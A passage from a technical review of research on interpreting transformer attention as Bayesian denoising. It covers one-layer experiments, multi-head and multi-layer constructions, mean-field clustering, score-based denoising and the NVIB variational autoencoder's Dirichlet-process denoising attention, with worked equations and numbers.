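For subspaces, linear attention learned a product $c\beta$ of 0.327, against the predicted 1/3. The finite context accounts for the difference. Averaging over 500 vectors gives only an estimate of the projection, and its sampling error makes slightly stronger shrinkage worthwhile. For an 8-dimensional subspace the best product is

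$$\frac{1/3}{1 + 9/500} \approx 0.327$$

Softmax attention reached a similar, nearly optimal error with $c = 1.607$ and $\beta = 0.194$. The product is 0.312, again near 1/3, but the individual values don't fit the Bayesian reading of the head. They imply a noise variance of about 5.2 when the true value is 1, and the layer then multiplies the posterior mean by 1.6. On Gaussian data with unlimited context, softmax attention is also a linear function of the query, and its output depends on $c$ and $\beta$ only through their product. A small $\beta$ spreads the weight over many of the 500 context vectors, which reduces sampling error and probably explains why training favoured it.

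The sphere task shows a milder form of the same ambiguity. The learned scales differed slightly from the predicted ones. To see how much this mattered, Smart and colleagues calculated the error on a 50 by 50 grid of values of $c$ and $\beta$. The low errors formed a long valley that roughly followed a curve of constant $c\beta$ and contained both the learned and the predicted values. There was a second valley where both scales were negative. A head with negative scales gives the most weight to the context vectors least like the query and then reverses the sign of their average. This has the same effect on a sphere, because $z$ and $-z$ are equally common.

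For clusters, the layer learned $c \approx 1$ but a query-key scale of only 5.127, about half the predicted 10, which implies a noise variance of 0.195 instead of 0.1. The valley again explains how the error could stay low. Moving the scale from 10 to 5.127 changes the error little, so training pushes the scale only weakly toward the predicted value. With 500 context vectors and 800 training prompts, the lowest point of the valley also shifts from sample to sample. The prediction is only approximate here because it assumes clusters of zero width.

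A low error is therefore good evidence that a layer denoises, but weak evidence about the noise variance it has learned. This matters for real transformers, where nobody knows the true noise variance and researchers might try to estimate it from the scale of the scores.

### Changing the task after training

Smart and colleagues then tested a layer trained on 8-dimensional subspaces on subspaces of other dimensions. With enough context, its performance declined only mildly, even on harder tasks that were absent from training. This is because the ideal weights have a product of $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, which does not depend on the dimension of the subspace, and the layer gets the subspace from the context. For linear attention with a weight product of 0.327 and 500 context vectors, the expected error is about 2 per cent above the optimum in 4 dimensions and 5 per cent above it in 12.

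The layer can adapt to a new prior within a prompt, but training fixes the noise variance in its weights, so a change in the noise would be much more harmful. Suppose the noise variance rises from 1 to 4 after training. The ideal shrinkage factor falls from 2/3 to 1/3, but the layer still uses 2/3. Even with unlimited context, its expected squared error is 16, compared with 10.67 for the new optimum, and it does no better than a layer that always returns zero.

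Another experiment multiplied every vector in the prompt by the same invertible matrix $A$ but kept the original $v$ as the target. Multiples of the identity are no longer optimal in this setup, because the value matrix has to undo $A$ and the query-key matrix has to correct for $A$'s effect on dot products. Both linear and softmax attention learned weights with the required structure. This makes it less likely that the earlier results arose only because training tends to produce near-identity matrices.

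### Clusters with width and a noisy context

Smart and colleagues use a clean context in their test, whereas *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* analyses a case where the context vectors are as noisy as the query. The true vectors come from clusters with centres $\mu_k$, probabilities $\pi_k$ and variance $\gamma^2$ per coordinate. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ raises each cluster's variance to $t = \gamma^2 + \sigma^2$. The context is infinitely long, so there is no sampling error.

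If an observer knew that $y$ came from cluster $k$, the best estimate would be a compromise between $y$ and the centre $\mu_k$. Without that knowledge, the observer averages over the clusters:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid y] = \frac{\gamma^2}{t}\, y + \frac{\sigma^2}{t} \sum_k w_k(y)\, \mu_k$$

$$w_k(y) = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\log \pi_k + \frac{\mu_k \cdot y}{t} - \frac{\|\mu_k\|^2}{2t}\right)$$

The first term of the estimate is the shrunken observation. The second is a weighted average of the cluster centres, where $w_k(y)$ is the probability that $y$ came from cluster $k$.

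A softmax head produces something very similar. With scaled identity matrices, its output in the limit of infinite context is

$$c\left(\beta t\, y + \sum_k a_k(y)\, \mu_k\right), \qquad a_k(y) = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(\log \pi_k + \beta\, \mu_k \cdot y\right)$$

The observation $y$ appears in the output because each cluster has some width. Within a cluster, the head gives more weight to vectors that point toward $y$, which moves the cluster's average by $\beta t\, y$. The output also depends on $\log \pi_k$ without a separate parameter for it, because common clusters supply more context vectors.

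Dot-product scores cannot encode the offset $-\|\mu_k\|^2 / 2t$. For centres $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with $t = 5$, the offsets are $-0.9$ and $-0.1$, so the optimal denoiser multiplies the shorter centre's relative weight by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$, a factor the head omits. A learned query bias could supply the offsets for one known pair of centres like these, but not for centres that change from prompt to prompt. When all centres have the same length, the offsets are equal and cancel.

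The formula for the head may also explain why the learned scale in Smart and colleagues' cluster task was below 10. Their context was clean, so the cluster variance of 0.02 replaces $t$ in the head's output. With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the head returns $0.2\,y$ plus the full weighted average of the centres. The optimal denoiser returns $0.167\,y$ plus only 0.833 times a weighted average of them. The predicted scales therefore tend to make the output too long, and lowering $\beta$ to 5.127 reduces the $y$ term to $0.103\,y$.

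### Why one head is usually not enough

From here on, there are two clusters whose centres have equal length, and the context is noisy again. To get the right probabilities for the clusters, a head with scaled identity matrices needs $\beta = 1/t$. Its output is then

$$c\left(y + \sum_k w_k(y)\, \mu_k\right)$$

The optimal denoiser multiplies $y$ by $\gamma^2/t$ and the average of the centres by $\sigma^2/t$. The head multiplies both by the same factor $c$, so it can be optimal only if $\gamma^2 = \sigma^2$, in which case $c = 1/2$.

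More general matrices do not help. Write $W$ for $W^{KQ}$, $V$ for $W^{PV}$ and $\Delta$ for the difference between the two centres. When $y$ is very long, the term that is linear in $y$ dominates the output, so it has to be right by itself. This requires $WV = (\gamma^2/t^2)\, I$, and since the matrices are square, $VW$ has the same value. The right cluster probabilities require $W\Delta^\top = \Delta^\top / t$, and the right factor on the centres requires $\Delta V = (\sigma^2/t)\, \Delta$. Calculating $\Delta V W \Delta^\top$ in two ways gives

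$$\frac{\gamma^2}{t^2}\|\Delta\|^2 = \Delta\,(VW)\,\Delta^\top = (\Delta V)(W \Delta^\top) = \frac{\sigma^2}{t^2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

so $\gamma^2$ and $\sigma^2$ must be equal. If the clusters are equally common, the head could also swap the roles of the two centres, but this changes the sign of both $\Delta V$ and $W\Delta^\top$ and leads to the same conclusion.

Two heads can always represent the optimal denoiser. Take centres $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, equally common, with cluster variance 1 and noise variance 4. For the observation $(3, 1)$, the cluster probabilities are 0.769 and 0.231, and the best estimate is

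$$0.2 \times (3, 1) + 0.8 \times (2.306, 0.694) \approx (2.444,\ 0.756)$$

Suppose the first head's value matrix keeps only the first coordinate and multiplies it by 0.8. To contribute the correct $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ from the observation, the first coordinate of the projected query must be 0.15. The value matrix discards the second coordinate, so the head can set the query's second coordinate to $-0.25$ to get the right scores. The two centres then have scores of 0.45 and $-0.75$. Their difference of 1.2 gives the correct probabilities, and the head returns $(2.444, 0)$. The second head does the same for the other coordinate and returns $(0, 0.756)$. Each head uses the direction it discards to adjust how it selects clusters without changing its shrinkage.

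*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* also reports training two heads on these two clusters by stochastic gradient descent, which brought the error close to the optimum. This is numerical evidence for one small case, and the paper does not prove that training always finds the solution.

### What linear attention loses

With infinite context, any network of only linear attention layers computes a linear function of $y$, however many heads or layers it has. The optimal denoiser is not linear, because its average of the centres stays bounded, approaching one centre as $y$ moves far in one direction and the other centre as $y$ moves far in the opposite direction. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* proves that linear attention's expected error therefore exceeds the optimum by some fixed amount, whereas two softmax heads reach the optimum exactly.

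The theorem does not quantify the difference. In the two-cluster example, the optimal expected squared error is about 2.99, and the best linear function has an error of 4.63. Most of this difference arises because linear attention cannot add a constant to its output. The best linear function plus a constant has an error of 3.12, about 4 per cent above the optimum. For a single known mixture like this one, adding a bias vector to linear attention would give most of the improvement that softmax selection gives.

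Smart and colleagues found that linear attention did about as well as softmax attention on spheres but less well on clusters.

### One set of weights for new clusters

The weights in the two-head solution depend on where the cluster centres are, so they suit only one pair of clusters. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* gives another construction that uses the context to adapt to new clusters. This construction uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in transformers.

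Let $a = \sigma^2/t$. The first head uses $\beta = 1/t$ and $c = a$. With its residual connection it returns

$$y + a\left(y + \sum_k w_k(y)\, \mu_k\right) = (1 + a)\, y + a \sum_k w_k(y)\, \mu_k$$

The second head has zero weights, so its residual connection supplies a copy of $y$. The output matrix subtracts $2a$ times this copy, which leaves $(1 - a)\, y + a \sum_k w_k(y)\, \mu_k$. This is the optimal denoiser, because $1 - a = \gamma^2/t$. The weights depend only on the two variances, so the same layer is optimal for every pair of distinct centres of equal length and for any cluster proportions.

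In the example, $a = 0.8$. The first head with its residual connection returns $(7.244, 2.356)$ for the observation $(3, 1)$. Subtracting $1.6 \times (3, 1)$ gives the best estimate, $(2.444, 0.756)$.

This construction shows that the algebraic identity is distinct from the claim that a layer denoises. By the identity, the first head's average before the value matrix is a posterior mean for some prior. That average is $(5.306, 1.694)$, which is farther from both centres than the observation is, so it is a poor estimate of the true vector. But the layer as a whole is the best possible denoiser, which we would miss if we tested only the average inside each head.

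In *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs*, Li, Min and Vidal (2026) prove that training can find a near-optimal solution in a related setting. Their layer has one softmax head and receives only noisy vectors from Gaussian clusters. As in diffusion models, it learns to predict the noise, here by subtracting the attention average from each vector and rescaling the difference. Gradient descent brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to the optimum, given enough dimensions, vectors per prompt and training steps. The required number of vectors rises as the noise increases and as the least common cluster becomes rarer.

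The trained head mostly averages vectors from the same cluster, so their noise cancels and the average approaches the cluster's centre. The proof requires orthogonal centres and compares the layer with an oracle that knows which cluster each vector came from. Under the theorem's conditions, the oracle is hardly better than the optimal denoiser. Uncertainty about the cluster therefore adds very little error here, whereas it accounts for nearly half the error in the two-cluster example. The solution that Li and colleagues analyse still works when the cluster proportions change, but they do not show that it adapts to new clusters.

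### From these layers to practical transformers

These results show that a single layer can denoise optimally or nearly so, and that ordinary training can find suitable weights. But the training loss in every case directly rewards denoising, and a language model's heads aren't given clean target vectors, so the results don't establish that those heads learn to denoise too.

The tested layer is also less constrained than a practical attention head. Its vectors have 16 coordinates and its query-key matrix is a full 16-by-16 matrix, so it can represent a multiple of the identity. Smart and colleagues point out that combining the query and key matrices into one loses no generality only if the keys have at least as many dimensions as the vectors. A head with 64-dimensional keys and 1,024-dimensional context vectors cannot represent a multiple of the identity, although several heads together might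 come closer. Smart and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Trockman and Kolter that trained transformers sometimes have query-key and value matrices resembling a multiple of the identity plus small random entries. This is indirect evidence for the denoising account, because a head could have such matrices without its queries being noisy versions of anything.

The data are simpler too, with context vectors drawn independently from one distribution, in no particular order, and noise of the same known strength in every direction. In a July 2025 talk on the work, Smart and colleagues listed uneven noise, positional embeddings and models with several heads or layers as next steps. In *From Softmax to Score*, Rosu, Carin and Cheng (2025) prove that attention updates can exactly reproduce several denoising algorithms, including the score-based method used in diffusion models. They also go beyond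 synthetic vectors by testing the theory on image denoising.

The clean context may be the least realistic assumption. If a query in a transformer is noisy, the context vectors probably are too, since in self-attention both come from the same earlier layers. With an infinite context and known variances, even a single layer can correct for this noise. With a limited number of noisy vectors, the model first has to estimate the prior from them, and *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* attributes this estimation to multiple layers.

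## Adding depth when the context itself is noisy

The algebraic identity takes the impulses as given, but in a transformer they come from earlier layers and are probably noisy. Placing impulses at noisy vectors makes the prior too spread out, so the posterior mean removes too little noise.

*Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, which shares two authors with the one-layer study, proposes that depth can correct the prior. In its task, the network receives only $N$ noisy vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and has to estimate the clean vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The clean vectors come from an unknown distribution, and each noisy vector is a clean one plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the noisy data and then uses it to interpret the same data.

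### Refinement and readout

The network works in two stages. The first, refinement, starts with $z_i^{(0)} = y_i$. Each layer then moves every vector a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a weighted average of all the vectors:

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = (1-\eta)\, z_i^{(\ell)} + \eta \sum_j a_{ij}\, z_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\left\|z_i^{(\ell)} - z_j^{(\ell)}\right\|^2\right)$$

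After $L$ layers, the refined vectors should be distributed roughly like the clean ones. The second stage, readout, returns to the original noisy vector $y_i$, which a long skip connection has carried past all these layers, and uses it as the query:

$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_j b_{ij}\, z_j^{(L)}, \qquad b_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\left\|y_i - z_j^{(L)}\right\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the posterior mean for a prior with equally weighted impulses at the refined vectors. In the memory interpretation of attention, refinement creates the stored patterns from the context.

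Refinement removes noise because a Gaussian-weighted average lies in the direction of higher density. By Tweedie's formula, the step from $z$ to the average is $1/\beta$ times the gradient of the log density of the vectors, after smoothing with a Gaussian of variance $1/\beta$. Adding noise spreads a distribution as heat spreads through a solid, and moving each point along the gradient of the log density reverses this. If the variance grows by 2 per unit of time, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ takes a time of $\sigma^2/2$ to add and the same time to remove. One layer covers $\eta/\beta$ of that time, so the depth needed is

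$$L \approx \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2\eta}$$

For $\beta = 20$, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this gives 50 layers. A larger step size $\eta$ reduces the number of layers, but $\eta$ has to stay below 1, so these values of $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ require more than 5 layers.

The rule is a leading-order approximation. For Gaussian data with clean variance $\tau^2$ per coordinate, *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* derives the exact time in the limit of small steps and infinite context. Converted into layers, it is

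$$L = \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2\eta} + \frac{1}{2\eta}\log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

With $\tau^2 = 1$, the worked case needs 52 layers instead of 50. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$ it needs about 70, and reaching a single point mass would take infinitely many, because the vectors approach it more and more slowly.

The right depth also depends on the noise, so a fixed network suits only one noise level. If the noise variance were 0.1 instead of 0.5, 50 layers would shrink Gaussian data with a clean variance of 1 to a variance of about 0.63.

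### Why the original vector has to come back

Refinement recovers the distribution of the clean vectors, but the refined vectors are not the best individual estimates. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean 0, clean variance 1, noise variance 0.5 and unlimited context, refinement reduces the variance from 1.5 to 1 by multiplying every value by $\sqrt{1/1.5} \approx 0.816$. Multiplying by $1/1.5 \approx 0.667$ gives the best estimates, which vary less than the true values because part of each true value can't be predicted from the observation.

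| Method | Output for $y = 3$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 3.00 | 0.500 |
| Refinement only | 2.45 | 0.367 |
| Readout only, from the noisy context | 2.25 | 0.344 |
| Refinement, then readout | 2.00 | 0.333 |
| One layer with a narrow kernel and a correction | 2.03 | 0.334 |

The table's last row is a serious objection to the idea that noisy context requires depth. Tweedie's formula needs only the density of the noisy data, and one layer can estimate that density's gradient. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* acknowledges that such an estimator converges to the optimum if the kernel narrows slowly enough as the context grows. With $\beta = 20$, the estimator multiplies the Gaussian-weighted average around $y$ by $\beta\sigma^2 = 10$ and subtracts $9y$, but this also multiplies any sampling error in the average by 10.

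Refinement instead takes many small steps and produces an explicit sample from the estimated prior. A network could in principle store this sample and use it to denoise new queries with little computation, though the paper leaves testing this to future work.

### Results on two clusters

The paper's main experiments use two equally common clusters in the plane, with centres at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The noise variance is 0.5, $\beta$ is 20 and the planned depth is 200 layers, so $\eta$ is 0.025. The experimenters set the weights by hand, so the results show what the procedure can do but not whether training would find it.

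The error approached that of the Bayes-optimal denoiser as context and depth increased, and the gains levelled off near the predicted depth. Refinement helped most when a noisy vector could plausibly have come from either cluster. Refinement alone could also come close to the optimum with enough depth and a carefully chosen $\beta$, but adding the readout made the result much less sensitive to $\beta$ and reduced the depth or context needed for the same error.

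The second coordinate shows how much a noisy prior can increase the error. Its clean variance is only 0.01, so the best denoiser shrinks the observed value almost to zero and has an expected squared error of 0.0098. A readout from the noisy context uses a variance of 0.51 instead, so even with unlimited context it keeps about half of the observed value. Its error is 0.130, 13 times the optimum.

The readout was also accurate in some cases where refinement did not recover the full prior but gathered the vectors into a few tight clumps near the dense regions of the data. A rough set of impulses near those regions can therefore be enough for an accurate readout.

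Higher dimensions are a bigger problem, because the averaging works only if each vector has many neighbours within the kernel's width. Suppose all 5,000 clean vectors are identical, so only noise separates the noisy ones. In two dimensions, with the experiment's $\beta$ and noise variance, the expected ratio of the other vectors' total weight to a vector's own weight in its average is about 240. In 16 dimensions the ratio is about one ten-millionth, so refinement would leave most vectors almost where they started. Raising it to 10 would require a $\beta$ of about 1.2, which makes the kernel wider than the noise.

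### The recovery theorem

*Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* also proves that the two stages together recover the Bayes-optimal denoiser in a certain limit. The proof replaces separate layers with continuous motion and discards noisy vectors farther than $R$ from the origin. It then takes three limits in a fixed order:

1. The number of context vectors $N$ goes to infinity, with $\beta$ and $R$ fixed.
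2. The cutoff $R$ goes to infinity, with $\beta$ fixed.
3. The sharpness $\beta$ goes to infinity.

Over any bounded region of queries, the largest difference between the two-stage estimate and the best estimate then tends to zero in expectation.

The order of the limits matters because a sharper kernel needs more context. If $\beta$ went to infinity first, each vector would attend only to itself and refinement would stop. The theorem gives no rate at which $N$ must grow with $\beta$, and no error bound for a finite context or a finite number of layers.

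It applies to priors for which the continuous motion is well behaved and recovers the clean distribution as $\beta$ grows. The paper verifies these conditions only for Gaussian priors. With a Gaussian prior, the best denoiser does not have to select between clusters, so the evidence for the two-cluster case is still only numerical.

### When repetition destroys information

If averaging improves the context, more layers might seem better. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* shows what can go wrong, using a simpler process in which the prior stays fixed and the exact denoiser repeatedly processes its own output. The true vector is one of two equally common points of equal length, $m_1$ and $m_2$. After one application, every output lies on the line segment between them. If $s$ is the position on this segment, with $s = 1$ at $m_1$, $s = -1$ at $m_2$ and $s = 0$ at the midpoint, the next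 application gives

$$s_{\text{next}} = \tanh(\lambda^2 s), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|m_1 - m_2\|}{2\sigma}$$

The number $\lambda$ is half the distance between the points divided by the standard deviation of the noise. When $\lambda \le 1$, $\tanh(\lambda^2 s)$ is always closer to zero than $s$, so every input ends up at the midpoint. When $\lambda > 1$, the midpoint is unstable, and almost every input moves to one of two stable positions, which approach $m_1$ and $m_2$ as $\lambda$ grows.

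With points at 1 and $-1$ and noise variance 0.5, $\lambda^2$ is 2. For an observation of 0.1, the first application returns the best estimate, 0.197, which only slightly favours the point at 1. Further applications return 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854, and the sequence converges to 0.958. The output ends close to 1 without any new evidence because each application treats the previous estimate as a new noisy observation. The expected squared error rises from about 0.23 after one application to 0.30 in the limit. With noise variance 2, $\lambda^2$ is 0.5 and repeated application takes every observation to 0, where the expected squared error is 1.

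The threshold also explains the earlier two-vector example, in which repeated attention led every query to the same point. Half the distance between those vectors is 1.12 and the noise standard deviation is 1.41, so their ratio $\lambda$ is 0.79. The common endpoint differed from the midpoint because the prior weights were unequal.

In refinement, the context also moves. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) shows that a simplified model of attention on a sphere coincides with blurring mean-shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves points towards local averages. Refinement is the same process without the restriction to a sphere. On a sphere in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement eventually merges into a single point, whatever the value of $\beta$, but separate clusters can survive for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. *Clustered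 Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that, in a related model, attention forms clusters only above a certain sharpness, while broader attention makes the vectors alike.

Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, find that clusters form in a time proportional to $\beta$ and take exponentially longer to merge. In the same units, the depth rule sets the stopping time at $\beta\sigma^2/2$, so for large $\beta$ a denoiser should stop long before the clusters merge.

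Real models show some of this behaviour. Rigollet presents measurements from ALBERT, a pretrained language model, showing that the vectors become increasingly similar from the input to layer 48. This is evidence of clustering, but it doesn't establish that the clusters lie near any cleaner version of the input.

### Removing noise with a narrowing kernel

Rosu and colleagues use depth differently. In their score-based construction, named after the score, the gradient of the log density, the context consists of clean training images that never change. Only the noisy query moves from layer to layer:

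$$y_{\ell+1} = y_\ell + \frac{\delta_\ell}{2\sigma_\ell^2}\left(\sum_i w_i(y_\ell)\, z_i - y_\ell\right), \qquad \sigma_{\ell+1}^2 = \sigma_\ell^2 - \delta_\ell$$

The weights $w_i$ come from a Gaussian kernel whose variance $\sigma_\ell^2$ is the variance of the noise left in the query at layer $\ell$. Each layer removes noise of variance $\delta_\ell$, so the kernel narrows with depth to match the remaining noise. In the two-stage account, by contrast, the context moves and the kernel width stays fixed throughout refinement.

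But the procedure doesn't return a posterior mean either. If the impulses are at the training images, it moves the query to one of them. Rosu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on small images and found that, given a noisy test image, the transformers produced a similar image from the training set.

In their measurements on the CIFAR-10 dataset with a Gaussian kernel, the root-mean-square error on test images fell from 20.4 after the first layer to 9.99 after the third, then rose to 10.15 after the sixth. Over the last three layers, a standard measure of distance from the distribution of real images fell from 99.7 to 19.7. Those layers made the outputs more realistic but slightly worse as estimates of the images the network was supposed to recover.

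Replacing the training images in the exact construction with 400 learned vectors per layer lowered the error from 10.08 to 7.23. The exact calculation is therefore not the best denoiser for new images, because they do not come from its prior of impulses at the training images. However, the learned vectors made the outputs much less realistic, raising the distance from 21.6 to 219.

Rosu and colleagues also trained six-layer networks on contexts in which every image was noisy. On handwritten digits, the error fell from layer to layer and with longer contexts. This is the closest evidence that training can produce something like refinement, although they restricted every weight matrix to a multiple of the identity and included no readout from the original input.

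### The distance from a practical transformer

The two-stage network uses a Gaussian kernel instead of a dot product, and the two give substantially different results unless all vectors have the same length. For Gaussian data with variance 1.5, $\beta = 20$ and unlimited context, the dot-product average around $z$ is $30z$, while the Gaussian-kernel average is $0.97z$. Refining with dot products would therefore push vectors outwards unless a normalisation layer kept their lengths equal.

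The network also has only one head, and all its layers share the same weights, which are multiples of the identity. It has no positional embeddings, normalisation layers or MLP blocks (the small networks that process each vector separately between attention layers). *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* only conjectures that trained transformers with several heads and learned matrices use the same mechanism.

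Other work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) assumes the clean vectors lie in several low-dimensional subspaces and interprets each multi-head layer as a step that moves noisy vectors towards these subspaces. *Universal priors* (2026) trains transformers on simulated data to estimate the unknown rates behind random counts. It assumes the transformers can approximate the Bayes estimator and checks this numerically, but does not analyse what individual layers do.

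Another difference is the long skip connection, which the readout needs to recover the original noisy vector because ordinary residual connections mix that vector with the layers' outputs. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* cites the Kimi Team's 2026 finding that attention across layers improves training stability and performance. This supports adding such connections, but the benefit could have causes other than denoising.

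## Replacing the impulses with uncertain components

Refinement handles a noisy context by moving the impulses from layer to layer. Denoising attention also allows the more direct approach of leaving each vector where it is and recording how uncertain it is. Because the formula works with any prior distribution, each impulse can become a Gaussian with its own centre, variance and weight.

Henderson and Fehr needed uncertain components for their variational autoencoder. It trains its decoder on random samples of the code, but after training it normally gives the decoder the average code instead. The average of a single-vector code is also a vector. When the code is a set of vectors, however, the average over all the sets that sampling could produce is a continuous distribution, because each vector could have landed anywhere around its centre. Denoising attention can read from both the sampled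 sets and their average, whereas ordinary attention cannot read from a continuous distribution.

### A distribution over mixtures

Sampling a code now means sampling a whole mixture, with no fixed limit on the number of components. The Dirichlet process is a standard tool for this. It has two parameters, a base distribution $G$ over vectors and a positive number $C$, the concentration. Each draw is a mixture of infinitely many impulses:

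$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \pi_i\, \delta_{z_i}, \qquad z_i \sim G$$

The locations $z_i$ are independent draws from $G$. The weights come from the infinite limit of the Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The weights are very unequal. In one standard way of generating them, they average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on when $C = 1$. When $C = 9$, the first weight averages only 1/10, and the total weight is spread over many more vectors.

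Fehr gives the mean and variance of the mass that a random mixture puts in any region $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(A)] = G(A), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[F(A)] = \frac{G(A)\,(1 - G(A))}{C + 1}$$

The base distribution is therefore the average mixture, and the concentration controls how much individual draws vary around it. If half the mass of $G$ lies in $A$, the mass that a random mixture places in $A$ has a standard deviation of 0.35 when $C = 1$ and 0.05 when $C = 99$.

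Such random mixtures suit attention, whose context vectors have no fixed number or order. The Dirichlet process also has a simple update rule. After someone observes $n$ draws $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from an unknown mixture $F$, the distribution over $F$ is again a Dirichlet process. Its concentration is $C + n$ and its base distribution is

$$\frac{C\,G + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{z_i}}{C + n}$$

There are now priors at two levels. For a single query, the mixture $F$ is still the prior over the true vector. The Dirichlet process describes uncertainty about $F$ itself, with a prior before the encoder processes the text and a posterior afterwards.

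### What the encoder supplies

NVIB starts from a Dirichlet process with concentration 1, whose base distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The encoder then produces one vector per token. From each vector, NVIB computes a centre $\mu_i$, a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each coordinate, and a pseudo-count $c_i$. The pseudo-count acts as a count of observed vectors near $\mu_i$, but it need not be a whole number.

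Applying the update rule to these imagined observations gives a posterior whose base distribution is a mixture of Gaussians:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \frac{c_i}{C}\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} c_i$$

The last component is the prior component, with $c_{n+1} = 1$, mean 0 and variance 1. It represents what the text leaves unknown. If two tokens have pseudo-counts of 6 and 3, the three components have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on average. Multiplying the tokens' pseudo-counts by ten changes these averages to 0.659, 0.330 and 0.011. It also makes the weights vary less, and the standard deviation of the first falls from 0.15 to 0.05. A pseudo-count of zero removes a token's vector from the mixture, and if every token has a pseudo-count of zero, only the prior component remains.

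Henderson and Fehr call this exact inference. The update rule is exact, but the observations are outputs of a trained network, so a pseudo-count of 6 may not reflect six observations' worth of evidence.

### Training on samples

During training, NVIB draws one vector from each component and one list of weights:

$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\, \varepsilon_i, \quad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{n+1}) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(c_1, \dots, c_{n+1})$$

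The result is a finite mixture of impulses, so denoising attention takes the form given earlier for such mixtures. It adds $\log \pi_i$ to each score and subtracts the norm term $\|z_i\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d}$ before the softmax.

Henderson and Fehr prove that drawing the total weight of every component first, and then sampling within each component, leaves the Dirichlet process unchanged. This avoids picking a component at random for each sampled vector, a discrete choice that has no derivative, so training could not adjust the encoder through it. They also limit the number of sampled vectors, because the loss compares two Dirichlet processes and can be infinite when the processes are infinite.

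The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_R + \lambda_D L_D + \lambda_G L_G$$

$L_R$ measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the text. The other two terms add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how much information the code carries. $L_G$ covers the vectors:

$$L_G = \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \frac{c_i}{C} \sum_k \left(\mu_{ik}^2 + \sigma_{ik}^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_{ik}^2\right)$$

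Here $k$ runs over coordinates and $\kappa$ is the number of sampled vectors. A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 costs nothing. One with mean 2 and variance 0.25 costs 2.32, before multiplying by $\kappa$ and the component's weight. $L_D$ covers the weights. In the approximate form that Henderson and Fehr use, it is

$$L_D = \log\frac{\Gamma(C)}{\Gamma(C')} + (C - C')\left(\psi\!\left(\tfrac{C}{\kappa}\right) - \psi(C)\right) + \kappa \log\frac{\Gamma(C'/\kappa)}{\Gamma(C/\kappa)}$$

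where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\psi$ is the derivative of its logarithm, and $C'$ is the concentration of the prior. This penalty depends only on the total pseudo-count, so it rewards a smaller total but gives no reason to drop one vector rather than another. That choice depends on what the decoder needs and on $L_G$.

With ten sampled vectors, a total pseudo-count of 10 and $C' = 1$, the penalty is 9.87. Henderson and Fehr found that training was more stable with a milder standard of comparison, which allows each token a small pseudo-count without penalty. An allowance of 0.25 per token raises $C'$ to 3.5 for ten tokens and lowers the penalty to 2.56. The allowance also helps ensure that the encoder conveys some information.

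In a textbook variational autoencoder, both penalties have a weight of one, and the loss gives a lower bound on the log probability of the data. Henderson and Fehr divide both penalties by sentence length, divide $L_G$ by the number of coordinates as well, and then tune the weights. Their loss therefore no longer guarantees that bound and works as an adjustable trade-off between reconstruction and compression.

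### Evaluating with the mean distribution

After training, NVIB stops sampling and applies denoising attention to the base distribution $G$. Each component now has a width, so its estimate is a compromise between the query and its centre, as with the Gaussian clusters earlier. For one coordinate of one component, the exponent of prior times likelihood is

$$-\frac{(v - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(u - v)^2}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

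This is quadratic in $v$, so the product is again Gaussian in $v$, and its mean is where the derivative vanishes. Setting $(v - \mu)/\sigma^2 = (u - v)/\sqrt{d}$ and solving for $v$ gives the component's estimate:

$$m_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2\, u + \sqrt{d}\, \mu_i}{\sqrt{d} + \sigma_i^2}$$

With zero variance, the estimate is the component's centre, as in ordinary attention. As the variance grows, the estimate moves towards the query, because a wider component gives less information about where the true vector lies.

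The component's posterior probability depends on how well it predicts the query. A query generated from component $i$ has the component's own variance plus the noise variance, $r_i^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sqrt{d}$, so

$$\mathrm{DAttn}(u; G) = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\, m_i, \qquad w_i \propto c_i\; g(u; \mu_i, r_i^2)$$

Take the two context vectors of the earlier example as centres, with the same query $(1,1,0,0)$ and noise variance 2. The pseudo-counts are 6 and 3, and the prior component is included:

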